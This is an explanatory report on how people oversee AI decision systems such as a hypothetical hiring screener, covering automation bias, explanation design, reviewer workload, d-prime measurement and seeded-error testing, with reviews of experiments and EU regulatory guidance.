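Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. People did no better overall when they could request the AI's advice, or when they saw it only if they disagreed with the AI, than when they saw it at once. Under the last arrangement, people accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions they saw, but in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, they had made the same mistake and so received no warning. If the invented reviewers shared errors with the system at that rate, about 15 of the day's 60 errors would pass unnoticed.

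How often the AI was wrong helps reconcile these results. It was wrong in half of Yan's scenarios and a third of the cases in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, but in only 7.5% of the face comparisons. Judging first helps mainly when the output is wrong, so its overall value depends on how common errors are. In Yan's results, judging first gained 16.2 points on misleading advice and lost one point on good advice. At the hiring system's error rate of 5%, that means a gain of 0.8 points and a loss of about the same size. Among the 225 flagged applications, where nearly 19% of the ratings are wrong, the net gain is about two points. These figures come from a different task, and the loss on good advice may be due to chance, but they suggest reserving this procedure for the flagged applications. A recruiter may also be able to form her own view in eight minutes, but probably not in 90 seconds.

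The employer could go further and record the reviewer's first judgment so that she cannot quietly change it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science that follows this principle. Researchers must make certain decisions before seeing the results that follow from them, so the results cannot influence those decisions. The paper has no data on how long the researchers spent on these decisions or what they looked at.

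### Several points in one workflow

An organisation can combine several intervention points, as in the air traffic control case that Gaube and colleagues describe. There, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new routes. Each controller watches one sector of airspace continuously and responds to alerts. When the system recommends a route, the controller can accept it, modify it, override it, or first check with a pilot or supervisor. If the advice looks seriously unsafe, the controller can disable the recommendation function and go back to manual procedures.

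Supervisors watch several sectors at once and can split a sector when its controller has too much traffic. Controllers deal with individual false collision warnings. Every week or month, engineers and experienced controllers review error patterns, such as repeated false warnings, and they can replay a serious incident after it happens. Changes to the software often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

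This arrangement depends on conditions that few employers can match. Controllers are highly trained, know how the system tends to fail, and can check its predictions against other sources, such as radar and pilots. Gaube and colleagues use the case to illustrate their template and give no figures for how many errors people catch at each point.

The case also includes a fallback for when the normal systems are unusable. Nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, so switching everything off would not be safe. Many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems that do just enough for all aircraft to land as soon as possible. During such a failure, controllers follow different procedures and are harder to supervise. Afterwards, safety staff may restrict operations, ask the developers for a redesign and report to the regulator.

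The hiring system also needs a fallback for days when the flagging software fails or four of the five reviewers are ill. It can be much simpler, because a job application can wait. The software should by default hold every rejection until a reviewer releases it, since there may be nobody free to press a stop button.

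## What training, tools and time do overseers need?

An overseer can act only on a problem she has seen and understood. Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for monitoring: the right information must be available in time, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly.

Suppose the invented hiring system rates a nurse "unsuitable" because it could not read her professional registration. If the screen shows only the rating, the reviewer has no basis for judging it. If the scanned certificate is the ninth attachment and the reviewer has 90 seconds, she will probably not notice it. Even if she finds it, she may assume there was a good reason for rejecting it. Training might correct that assumption, but she would still need a screen that shows the missing information and more time to find the certificate.

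### Recommendations, mostly untested

In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Four concern support: that overseers know what to do, that they are in a fit state to do it, that they have the means to override the system, and that explaining an output improves oversight. Such assumptions failed in Poland's employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 and advisers were supposed to correct it. The advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override a classification, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to judge.

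The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, translates the criticism into practical measures. Among other things, an institution should:

- train overseers on the system's limits, with exercises based on known failures;
- test periodically how well they decide without the system;
- set a maximum workload for each shift and give them no other tasks while they oversee;
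- rotate them between tasks, and require "cool-down" periods for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions;
- make override controls easy to reach, and try out the interface with the people who will use it;
- let them stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.

The invented employer could copy most of this into its oversight specification, but it would have to supply numbers the EDPS leaves out, such as how many cases make a full shift. Quotas, rotation and cool-down periods are sensible precautions, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance supports them. But the checklist cites no trials of them, so an employer cannot tell from it how many missed errors a quota would prevent. Experimenters have paid much more attention to what appears on the overseer's screen, and their results cast doubt on some of the EDPS's advice.

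### Information that an overseer can check

An explanation helps most when it is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In the invented example, "no driving licence found" would be a useful explanation because a reviewer can look for the licence in seconds, whereas she would have to assess the whole application to check "limited customer orientation". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

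Easy-to-read explanations can lead overseers to worse decisions. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily interpretable explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and online crowdworkers who received AI suggestions about tutoring decisions as labels alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people made more mistakes with any of these than with no suggestion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, found that the features of an explanation that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

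The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* gives the most detailed comparison. People checked facts in AI-written sentences, in separate groups that each had one of nine kinds of assistance or none. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows some of the results for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
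|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Verdict only | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
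| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The right-hand column is the closest to a detection rate, and no form of assistance raised it significantly. The full explanation helped more than evidence alone when the AI was right, but the harm it did when the AI was wrong cancelled the gain. People relied on the information too much even though the screen displayed warnings in several places that it could be misleading.

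These results raise doubts about the EDPS's recommendation to show overseers a confidence score with each output. The scores in the DeepMind study were fairly well calibrated, and on these sentences they correctly indicated that the AI was not very reliable. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and score did worse than unassisted people. The score did not prevent this drop in accuracy, but it may not have caused it, since accuracy also fell when people saw the verdict alone, by an amount just short of statistical significance. The invented employer could use confidence scores to choose which applications reviewers read, without showing reviewers the score beside the rating.

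Some explanations mainly make people more sceptical of the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* reviews earlier research showing that contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's answer with an alternative, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the hiring example, reviewers would catch more wrong ratings but also override more correct ones.

### Time and attention

The EDPS points out that review time should depend on the judgment required. Confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes much less time than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. A recruiter can confirm at a glance that an applicant has a driving licence, but needs longer to judge whether ten years of running a shop would prepare someone to manage a hotel.

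People in the DeepMind study checked about 14 difficult sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. They had to search the web, which takes longer than reading an application, so the two tasks are not directly comparable, but 90 seconds for a whole application still looks very short.

Time pressure may affect the size of overseers' mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it did not make automation bias more frequent among pathology experts. In its purest form, the bias occurred in about 7% of cases. But under time pressure the experts' answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones, so the bias may have been more severe. An employer could therefore cut review time, count how often reviewers followed the system's incorrect answers, and wrongly conclude that the cut had done no harm.

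Monotony is a problem even when there is enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops on what overseers want from an interface. The 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, were computer science students and psychology researchers with marking experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient and unachievable, and some felt bored, tired or useless. They had better experiences when they looked for something specific, such as a student who might fail because the AI had been too strict.

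The participants asked for a clear account of their role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other people. In a second session, they designed interfaces on paper. All four groups included ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could concentrate on borderline or unusual ones. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative answers with other tutors. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each answer, so that overseers would not go back to marking every answer. An employer that needs a human decision on every rejection would have to keep that option.

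The study interprets these requests using SMART, a theory of work design which holds that good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. According to the theory, monotonous work reduces motivation because it seems less meaningful. An unmotivated reviewer may lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, even if she has the necessary skill and authority. A lack of feedback weakens people's sense of mastery because they cannot tell how well they are doing or whether their corrections changed anything.

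Nobody measured whether the proposed interfaces would help people catch more errors. Features that overseers ask for, such as the confidence scores these participants wanted, may not help them. Two groups also gave the AI a character, in one case a dancing penguin, although the study warns that a human-like or animal-like AI could encourage bias and over-reliance.

#### Making people think first

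Another way to hold attention is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces these designs to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

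However, a later paper, *AI Watchdog*, reports that three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs worked particularly badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who arguably need them most.

Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and put a deliberate error in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than the control group. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than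 this comparison supports. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions questions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions (odds ratio 0.45).

The same questions did make people revise their opinion of the draft more often than the control group did, but that difference also disappeared after adjustment. Changing her mind more often helps an overseer only if she ends up right more often. People's own impressions were again a poor guide, since those who answered both sets of questions rated them the most helpful.

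Extra questions can also distract people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether AI-written research guidelines helped people check an AI consultant's answers to complex questions. The guidelines had no overall benefit, and in the first wave of the experiment people who had them did worse on all three main measures. One possible reason is that the guidelines divided people's attention. The invented employer should therefore be wary of adding questions to the screen. There is better evidence for asking reviewers for their own rating before they see the system's, at least for flagged applications, where errors are common.

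### Training, feedback and practice

A reviewer who notices something odd still has to decide what it means. The EDPS recommends that training cover the system's capabilities and limits, examples of its failures and how to respond to them, the tools for intervening, and the aim of the task, including which kind of error matters more. Overseers also need criteria for a good decision when there is no clear right answer. The employer might have reviewers work through past applications that the system misjudged, such as those with scanned forms or foreign certificates.

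There is little evidence on how well showing overseers a system's failures during training works. The EDPS states that it can reduce automation bias, and cites one study, on diagnostic aids in industrial process control. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that in the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, in order to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. An employer that demonstrates a system using only its successes gives reviewers the same introduction, although the experiment cannot show how much that introduction contributed to the drop, because it had no comparison group that saw failures first.

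Knowing the job gives reviewers some protection against accepting wrong AI output. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 76% for crowdworkers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 doctors training in radiology, more advanced training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was too small for that figure to be reliable. Both results support using recruiters as reviewers, but neither suggests that expertise alone is enough.

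Practice may matter more than assistance. Between the first and third rounds of the DeepMind study, the average accuracy of people working without AI rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. They came from the same pool and had become more practised, although other changes over that time may have contributed. By the third round, showing people the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the full explanation, verdict and confidence score significantly reduced it. Tools that help beginners may therefore mislead experienced reviewers, so an employer should check its tools again once reviewers have gained experience.

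Reviewers may also lose skill if the AI does most of the work. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using AI undermines the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practise less and receive less feedback. They cite a 2025 study in several hospitals that raised concerns about deskilling among doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI. The EDPS gives an example from aviation. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots lacked adequate training to fly the aircraft manually in that situation, and all 228 people on board died.

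These are good reasons for overseers to practise without AI, although nobody has established how much practice is enough. The EDPS's checklist includes periodic tests without the system but no practice. Tests can show that a recruiter has lost the ability to judge an application, but she needs practice to regain it.

Overseers also need to know when they were wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback on past outcomes, which is hard to provide in hiring because the employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Seeded errors, known wrong outputs placed among real ones, can give reviewers feedback much sooner. Agreement from an AI is a poor substitute for such feedback. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9% of opportunities to adopt correct AI advice, but 64.5% when one AI confirmed their wrong answer.

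### A support package for the hiring example

The hypothetical employer could change its screen without using any reviewer time. For each flagged application, the software would first show the relevant passages and documents, with links to the originals. The reviewer would enter her own rating before seeing the system's rating, which would appear without a confidence score. The same screen would have buttons for changing the rating and holding letters.

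The rest of the package takes time from the reviewers' six hours a day. The minutes in this table are also invented, since no study establishes the right amounts.

| Support | Minutes per reviewer per day | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 30 | The EDPS recommends cool-down periods but cites no trial |
| Practice on applications without any AI assistance | 15 | Accuracy rose with practice in the DeepMind study, but there was no controlled test |
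| Feedback and discussion of unusual cases | 15 | Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback, and workshop participants wanted contact with colleagues |
| Exercises on known failures, one hour a week | 12 | The EDPS cites one study |

This comes to 72 minutes a day for each reviewer, or six hours for the team. The remaining 24 hours are enough to review 180 flagged applications instead of 225, at eight minutes each. The employer would set a quota of 36 applications per reviewer and give them no other work during those hours. Each reviewer would also need about two days of initial training, or 60 hours in total for the team.

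The package reduces the number of applications reviewed by a fifth. If errors are spread evenly across the flagged applications, reviewers will catch more errors only if the package increases their detection rate by more than a quarter. An increase from 60% to 80% would be barely enough, since reviewers would catch about 27 of the 42 errors in the flagged applications instead of 25. If their detection rate were already 80% without the package, raising it to 100% would only keep the number of errors caught the same.

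The employer could improve the result by dropping from review the 45 flagged applications least likely to contain an error. It could also hire a sixth reviewer. With the same support, six people could review 216 applications a day and, at a detection rate of 80%, catch about 32 errors.

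## How can an oversight arrangement be tested?

The invented employer's reviewers now have authority, a place in the workflow and a support package, but the employer has no evidence that they catch wrong ratings. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum contrast two ways of getting such evidence. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the required features exist, or testers can run an experiment in which overseers work on outputs that the testers know to be right or wrong.

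An auditor might use a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, but an arrangement that catches none of the day's 60 wrong ratings can pass such a checklist, including the European expert group's ALTAI list. Adding items only partly solves the problem, because an auditor could always ask for one more skill or a shorter maximum shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

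In an experiment, overseers would work for a set period while testers measured how many wrong outputs the overseers recognised and how accurately they overrode them. Testers could also compare two screens or two training courses. An experiment measures effectiveness directly, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Testers may have to repeat the experiment when the system is updated or the staff change.

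In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds with help from an AI system that became steadily less reliable. Recruitment took from October 2023 to May 2024, and the paper came out in November 2026. If an employer's test took that long, the provider would probably have replaced the tested version of the system by the time the results were ready. The physicians also had no patient present and no other clinical information, so a hospital could not assume that its own staff would perform the same way.

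The study also shows why testers need to define success before the test. The standard might be that overseers do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than they would without it. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians using it scored 81%, which was worse than the AI alone. When it was always wrong, they scored 58%, which was far better than the AI but worse than physicians did before they heard its advice. A tester who chose the standard after seeing these figures could report either success or failure from the same data.

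Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running a checklist first and adding an experiment if the results are not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The invented employer could answer "yes" to every item, and nothing would trigger the experiment. For high-risk systems, it would be safer to run a small test with real reviewers whatever the checklist shows, and a larger one after a major update or a poor result. The employer should also write down the pass mark beforehand, since Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that people could justify any arrangement as the "best possible" one in hindsight.

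### Deciding what counts as an error

Testers can measure a detection rate only if they know which outputs are wrong. Errors are easy to identify when the system has overlooked a driving licence, but much harder when the question is whether a shopkeeper could manage a hotel or whether a shortlist is fair.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider promises to meet the four-fifths rule on selection rates. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. An overseer might still consider it fair, and inviting one more woman would remove the difference entirely. EU non-discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so a court might reach either conclusion.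 Legal proceedings have no independent right answer, because the outcome of one procedure can be assessed only through another procedure.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, accept that testers must choose a standard of fairness before they can measure how well people detect unfairness. The result depends on that choice. An employer could report that its analyst noticed 70% of the months in which one group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of another's, but it could not claim that she noticed 70% of all unfair months.

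For individual ratings, the employer might ask three recruiters to judge past applications separately and use only those on which they agree. This gives the test defensible answers but makes it easier than the reviewers' actual work, because it removes the borderline applicants. The employer should report how many applications it dropped. If the recruiters disagreed about a third of the applications, no test could show whether reviewers handle that third correctly, and the employer would have reason to doubt what the system's "5% wrong" figure means.

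### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. The EDPS suggests using it as an indicator for oversight, alongside the error detection rate. But a low override rate can mean a good system or inattentive reviewers, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high rate need not mean good oversight. The paper recommends also reviewing individual cases, the reasons for rejecting outputs, and the time spent on reviews.

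Signal detection theory is a method from psychology for studying judgments based on imperfect evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that accuracy depends both on how well people can tell two situations apart and on how cautious they are about responding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply this to oversight by treating an AI error as the signal. An overseer's sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her response bias is how readily she reports an error for a given amount of perceived evidence.

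The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′*, pronounced "d-prime":

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(wrong override rate)

The wrong override rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. An overseer who overrides correct and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many she overrides. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output.

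Suppose that three reviewers each work through the same 1,200 invented applications, with 60 wrong ratings among them. Reviewer C overrides at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Wrong override rate | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Errors caught | 36 | 48 | 7 or 8 |
| Correct ratings changed | 114 | 342 | 142 or 143 |
| Total overrides | 150 | 390 | 150 |
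| *d′* | about 1.53 | about 1.37 | 0 |
| Wrong ratings at the end | 138 | 354 | about 195 |

B overrides far more often than A and catches more errors, but is worse at telling wrong ratings from correct ones. A and C override equally often, although C does no better than chance at choosing which ratings to override. A manager who saw only the number of overrides would rank B first and could not tell A and C apart.

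A good *d′* does not guarantee a good result either. All three reviewers leave more wrong ratings than the 60 they started with, because correct ratings outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. With the same *d′*, reviewer A could do better by overriding only when very sure, but would at best correct 7 or 8 errors and wrongly change about 4 correct ratings, a net gain of three or four a day. A would be more useful on the 225 flagged applications, where 42 ratings are wrong. At the rates in the table, A would correct about 25 of those and wrongly change about 18 others. An employer therefore needs to know *d′*, how readily reviewers override, and how common errors are in the work it gives them.

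Separating sensitivity from response bias also helps in choosing a remedy. A reviewer with a low *d′* probably needs more time, better information or more knowledge of the job. A reviewer who can recognise errors but seldom acts on them may need different instructions, or relief from writing a report after every override.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) illustrates how measuring only accuracy can miss a change in response bias, which is how readily people answer "yes" for a given amount of evidence. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. However, people who saw an AI recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation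 had about the same threshold as those with no AI. Participants were looking for a theme rather than an AI error, so the experiment did not measure oversight itself. Still, an employer comparing two screens for reviewing job applications could find the same accuracy with both and overlook that reviewers reject more good applicants with one and interview more weak applicants with the other.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. All the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so this is weak evidence of how experienced recruiters would behave.

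Organisations can also record when people discover errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies using AI in their own research should sample its outputs and record what review each one received, how serious any defects were, and whether people found them during review, after review or once the output was in use. The invented employer could similarly record whether people found errors in ratings before or after the rejection letter was sent. These records would reveal some of the errors that reviewers miss, but not those that nobody ever notices, which may be most of the missed errors in hiring.

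### Seeded errors

Seeded errors avoid that problem, because the testers know where the errors are and can count how many the reviewers recognise.

Airports have long tested X-ray screeners by using software to add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report them. The added images counteract this and give screeners regular feedback. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they find too few of the added threats.

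The images have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through another, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose, but a screener who learns to recognise the fakes could score well without being any better at finding a real weapon. The hypothetical employer would do better to reuse past applications that the system misjudged than to make up new ones.

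#### How many are enough?

If reviewers' true detection rate is *p*, the number of seeded errors needed to estimate it to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The number of seeded errors needed is highest when *p* is 50%. At that value, a margin of ten percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96, and a margin of five points requires about 384. These figures assume that the seeded errors are varied and typical of real errors. If all 96 were the same missing licence, the test would mostly measure whether reviewers check licences.

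With the support package, the employer's five reviewers check 180 applications a day. If nine of these were seeded each day, the team would see 96 seeded applications in about eleven working days, and reviewing them would take 72 minutes a day. Finding 96 real errors would require rereading about 1,920 randomly chosen applications, which would take 192 hours at six minutes each.

Testing reviewers individually is much slower, because giving each of them 96 seeded errors would take nearly eleven weeks. After only 20 seeded errors, a reviewer who catches 80% in the long run could easily score 65%, so an early individual score would be a poor basis for discipline.

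To calculate *d′*, the employer also needs ratings it knows to be correct, possibly more of them than ratings it knows to be incorrect. If reviewers wrongly override about 4% of correct ratings, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes about 370 known correct ratings. This precision matters most when reviewers check all 1,200 applications, because even a rate of about 4% can then cancel out the benefit of review.

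#### In a test room or in the real queue?

The two official texts that recommend seeded errors differ on where to use them. Spain's AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that makes a system produce some wrong outputs. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it to test and train people before the system goes live. In AESIA's example, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The mode should work only in test environments, because false outputs in live use could cause real errors, but the test cases may resemble real ones.

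The EDPS lists regular "anomaly injections" as a way to keep overseers attentive, and wants institutions to record how accurately and quickly they respond. It says the tests must not harm anyone or make the overseers perform worse, but it does not limit the injections to a test environment.

AESIA's restriction is safer for applicants, but reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and a separate test doesn't help keep them attentive during everyday work. Putting falsified ratings in the real queue solves both problems but needs safeguards. If the employer falsified the ratings of 96 real applicants and reviewers caught 80% of them, about 19 people would be left with false ratings that could keep them from getting an interview, unless the software reliably restored the originals.

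The employer can avoid this by seeding copies of old applications, with names and other identifying details changed, and never altering a real applicant's rating. The software must block letters to these fictitious applicants and keep their ratings out of the monthly figures and any data used to retrain the system. This seems consistent with the reason for AESIA's restriction, though not with its wording. The employer would also have to check that data protection law allows it to reuse the applications. Some risk to real applicants would remain, because time spent on fictitious applications leaves less for real ones.

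Seeding could also damage reviewers' trust in their employer and in the system. If they discover secret tests, they may feel the employer is trying to catch them out. They may start looking for seeded errors, or become so suspicious that they override more correct ratings. The employer should therefore tell them that it seeds errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results, without revealing which applications are affected. Soon after they review each seeded application, it should show them the correct answer. It should also monitor the wrong override rate, since a rise after seeding begins would mean that the test was changing how reviewers work.

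How much seeded errors help reviewers stay alert depends on how rare real errors are. Nearly one in five of the invented employer's flagged ratings is already wrong, so adding a few more will hardly make reviewers more alert. Seeding should help more when a system is right 999 times out of 1,000 and a reviewer could go for days without seeing an error.

### Can anyone prove that an overseer was aware of automation bias?

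Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this duty is hard to enforce because awareness is an inner state. Courts do establish inner states, such as intent in criminal cases, but they would have little evidence of an overseer's awareness.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than warn reviewers about bias. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the warning worked. If awareness is meant to reduce bias, evidence of bias could show that the provider had failed in its duty. They argue that deployers have a similar duty where they control the causes of bias, such as workload.

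It is hard to prove that automation bias occurred. One wrong decision rarely shows it, because a reviewer who approved a bad rating may have been tired or may simply have agreed with it. Psychologists establish bias from many decisions, usually in experiments, and recreating a workplace for a court case would probably be too slow and expensive. A standard test for automation bias might one day make proving it cheaper. But courts might give such a test little weight, because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

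For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable method. An expert could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias and look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions. In the invented example, a log showing 240 approvals at four seconds each would be strong evidence that nobody read the applications. Eight minutes each would be much weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can spend that time looking for reasons to agree with the system.

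Seeded errors would give the expert many decisions to examine instead of one. They would show how often reviewers missed errors, but not whether the system's rating was the cause. To test that, the employer could have some reviewers judge the same applications without seeing the rating. If those reviewers misjudged 20% of the applications and reviewers who saw the wrong rating misjudged 40%, the difference would be good evidence of automation bias. With about 80 misrated applications in each group, a test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

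Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could be the "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring it of every high-risk system. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. The draft European standard on human oversight would be an obvious place for such a reference, since DIN's contents list for the draft includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

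They also point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, which may encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. A test that counted only missed errors would add to that incentive. If reviewers had to catch at least 75% of errors to pass, Reviewer B would pass and Reviewer A would fail, even though B wrongly changes 342 correct ratings and A changes 114.

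## How well do people catch AI errors in experiments?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on overseers in hiring, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, some with advice from an AI system that discriminated and some with advice from one designed not to. The professionals followed both systems equally often.

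### Fair and discriminatory advice

The applicants were 528 members of the public. In February 2023, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, the points tripled, and they decided how many to return. On average, they got 61 sums right and returned 108 points.

The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well at each task. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

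That summer, human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Each of the 1,411 participants judged 12 pairs of applicants. Of these participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

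Even when the AI's grades favoured one applicant as strongly as possible, participants chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how much worse they did as a result.

| | Bankers: points repaid per 100 lent | Human resources: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Discriminatory AI, participants' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Discriminatory AI, its recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
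| Fair AI, participants' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, its recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, with or without AI, although following the AI's advice would have earned them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment.

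The advice still affected who the professionals chose. The study's regression implies that without AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals treated the two about equally.

The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals still preferred Germans. With the discriminatory AI, the gender bias reversed to disadvantage women, mainly in the choices of male professionals. The bias against Italians also grew, most among Italian professionals, who had shown none without AI advice. Advice that people mostly ignore can still bias their decisions if it always favors the same groups.

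The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias. That bias had favoured women, though a reader could easily assume the opposite.

The experiment is good evidence that a warning about discrimination is not enough. It is weaker evidence about whether overseers can detect discrimination, because the researchers had already told participants about it. Participants also had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory AI's advice, because the applicants it recommended performed better than those recommended by the fair AI. An employer that rewards recruiters only for the performance of new staff would create the same conflict between reward and fairness.

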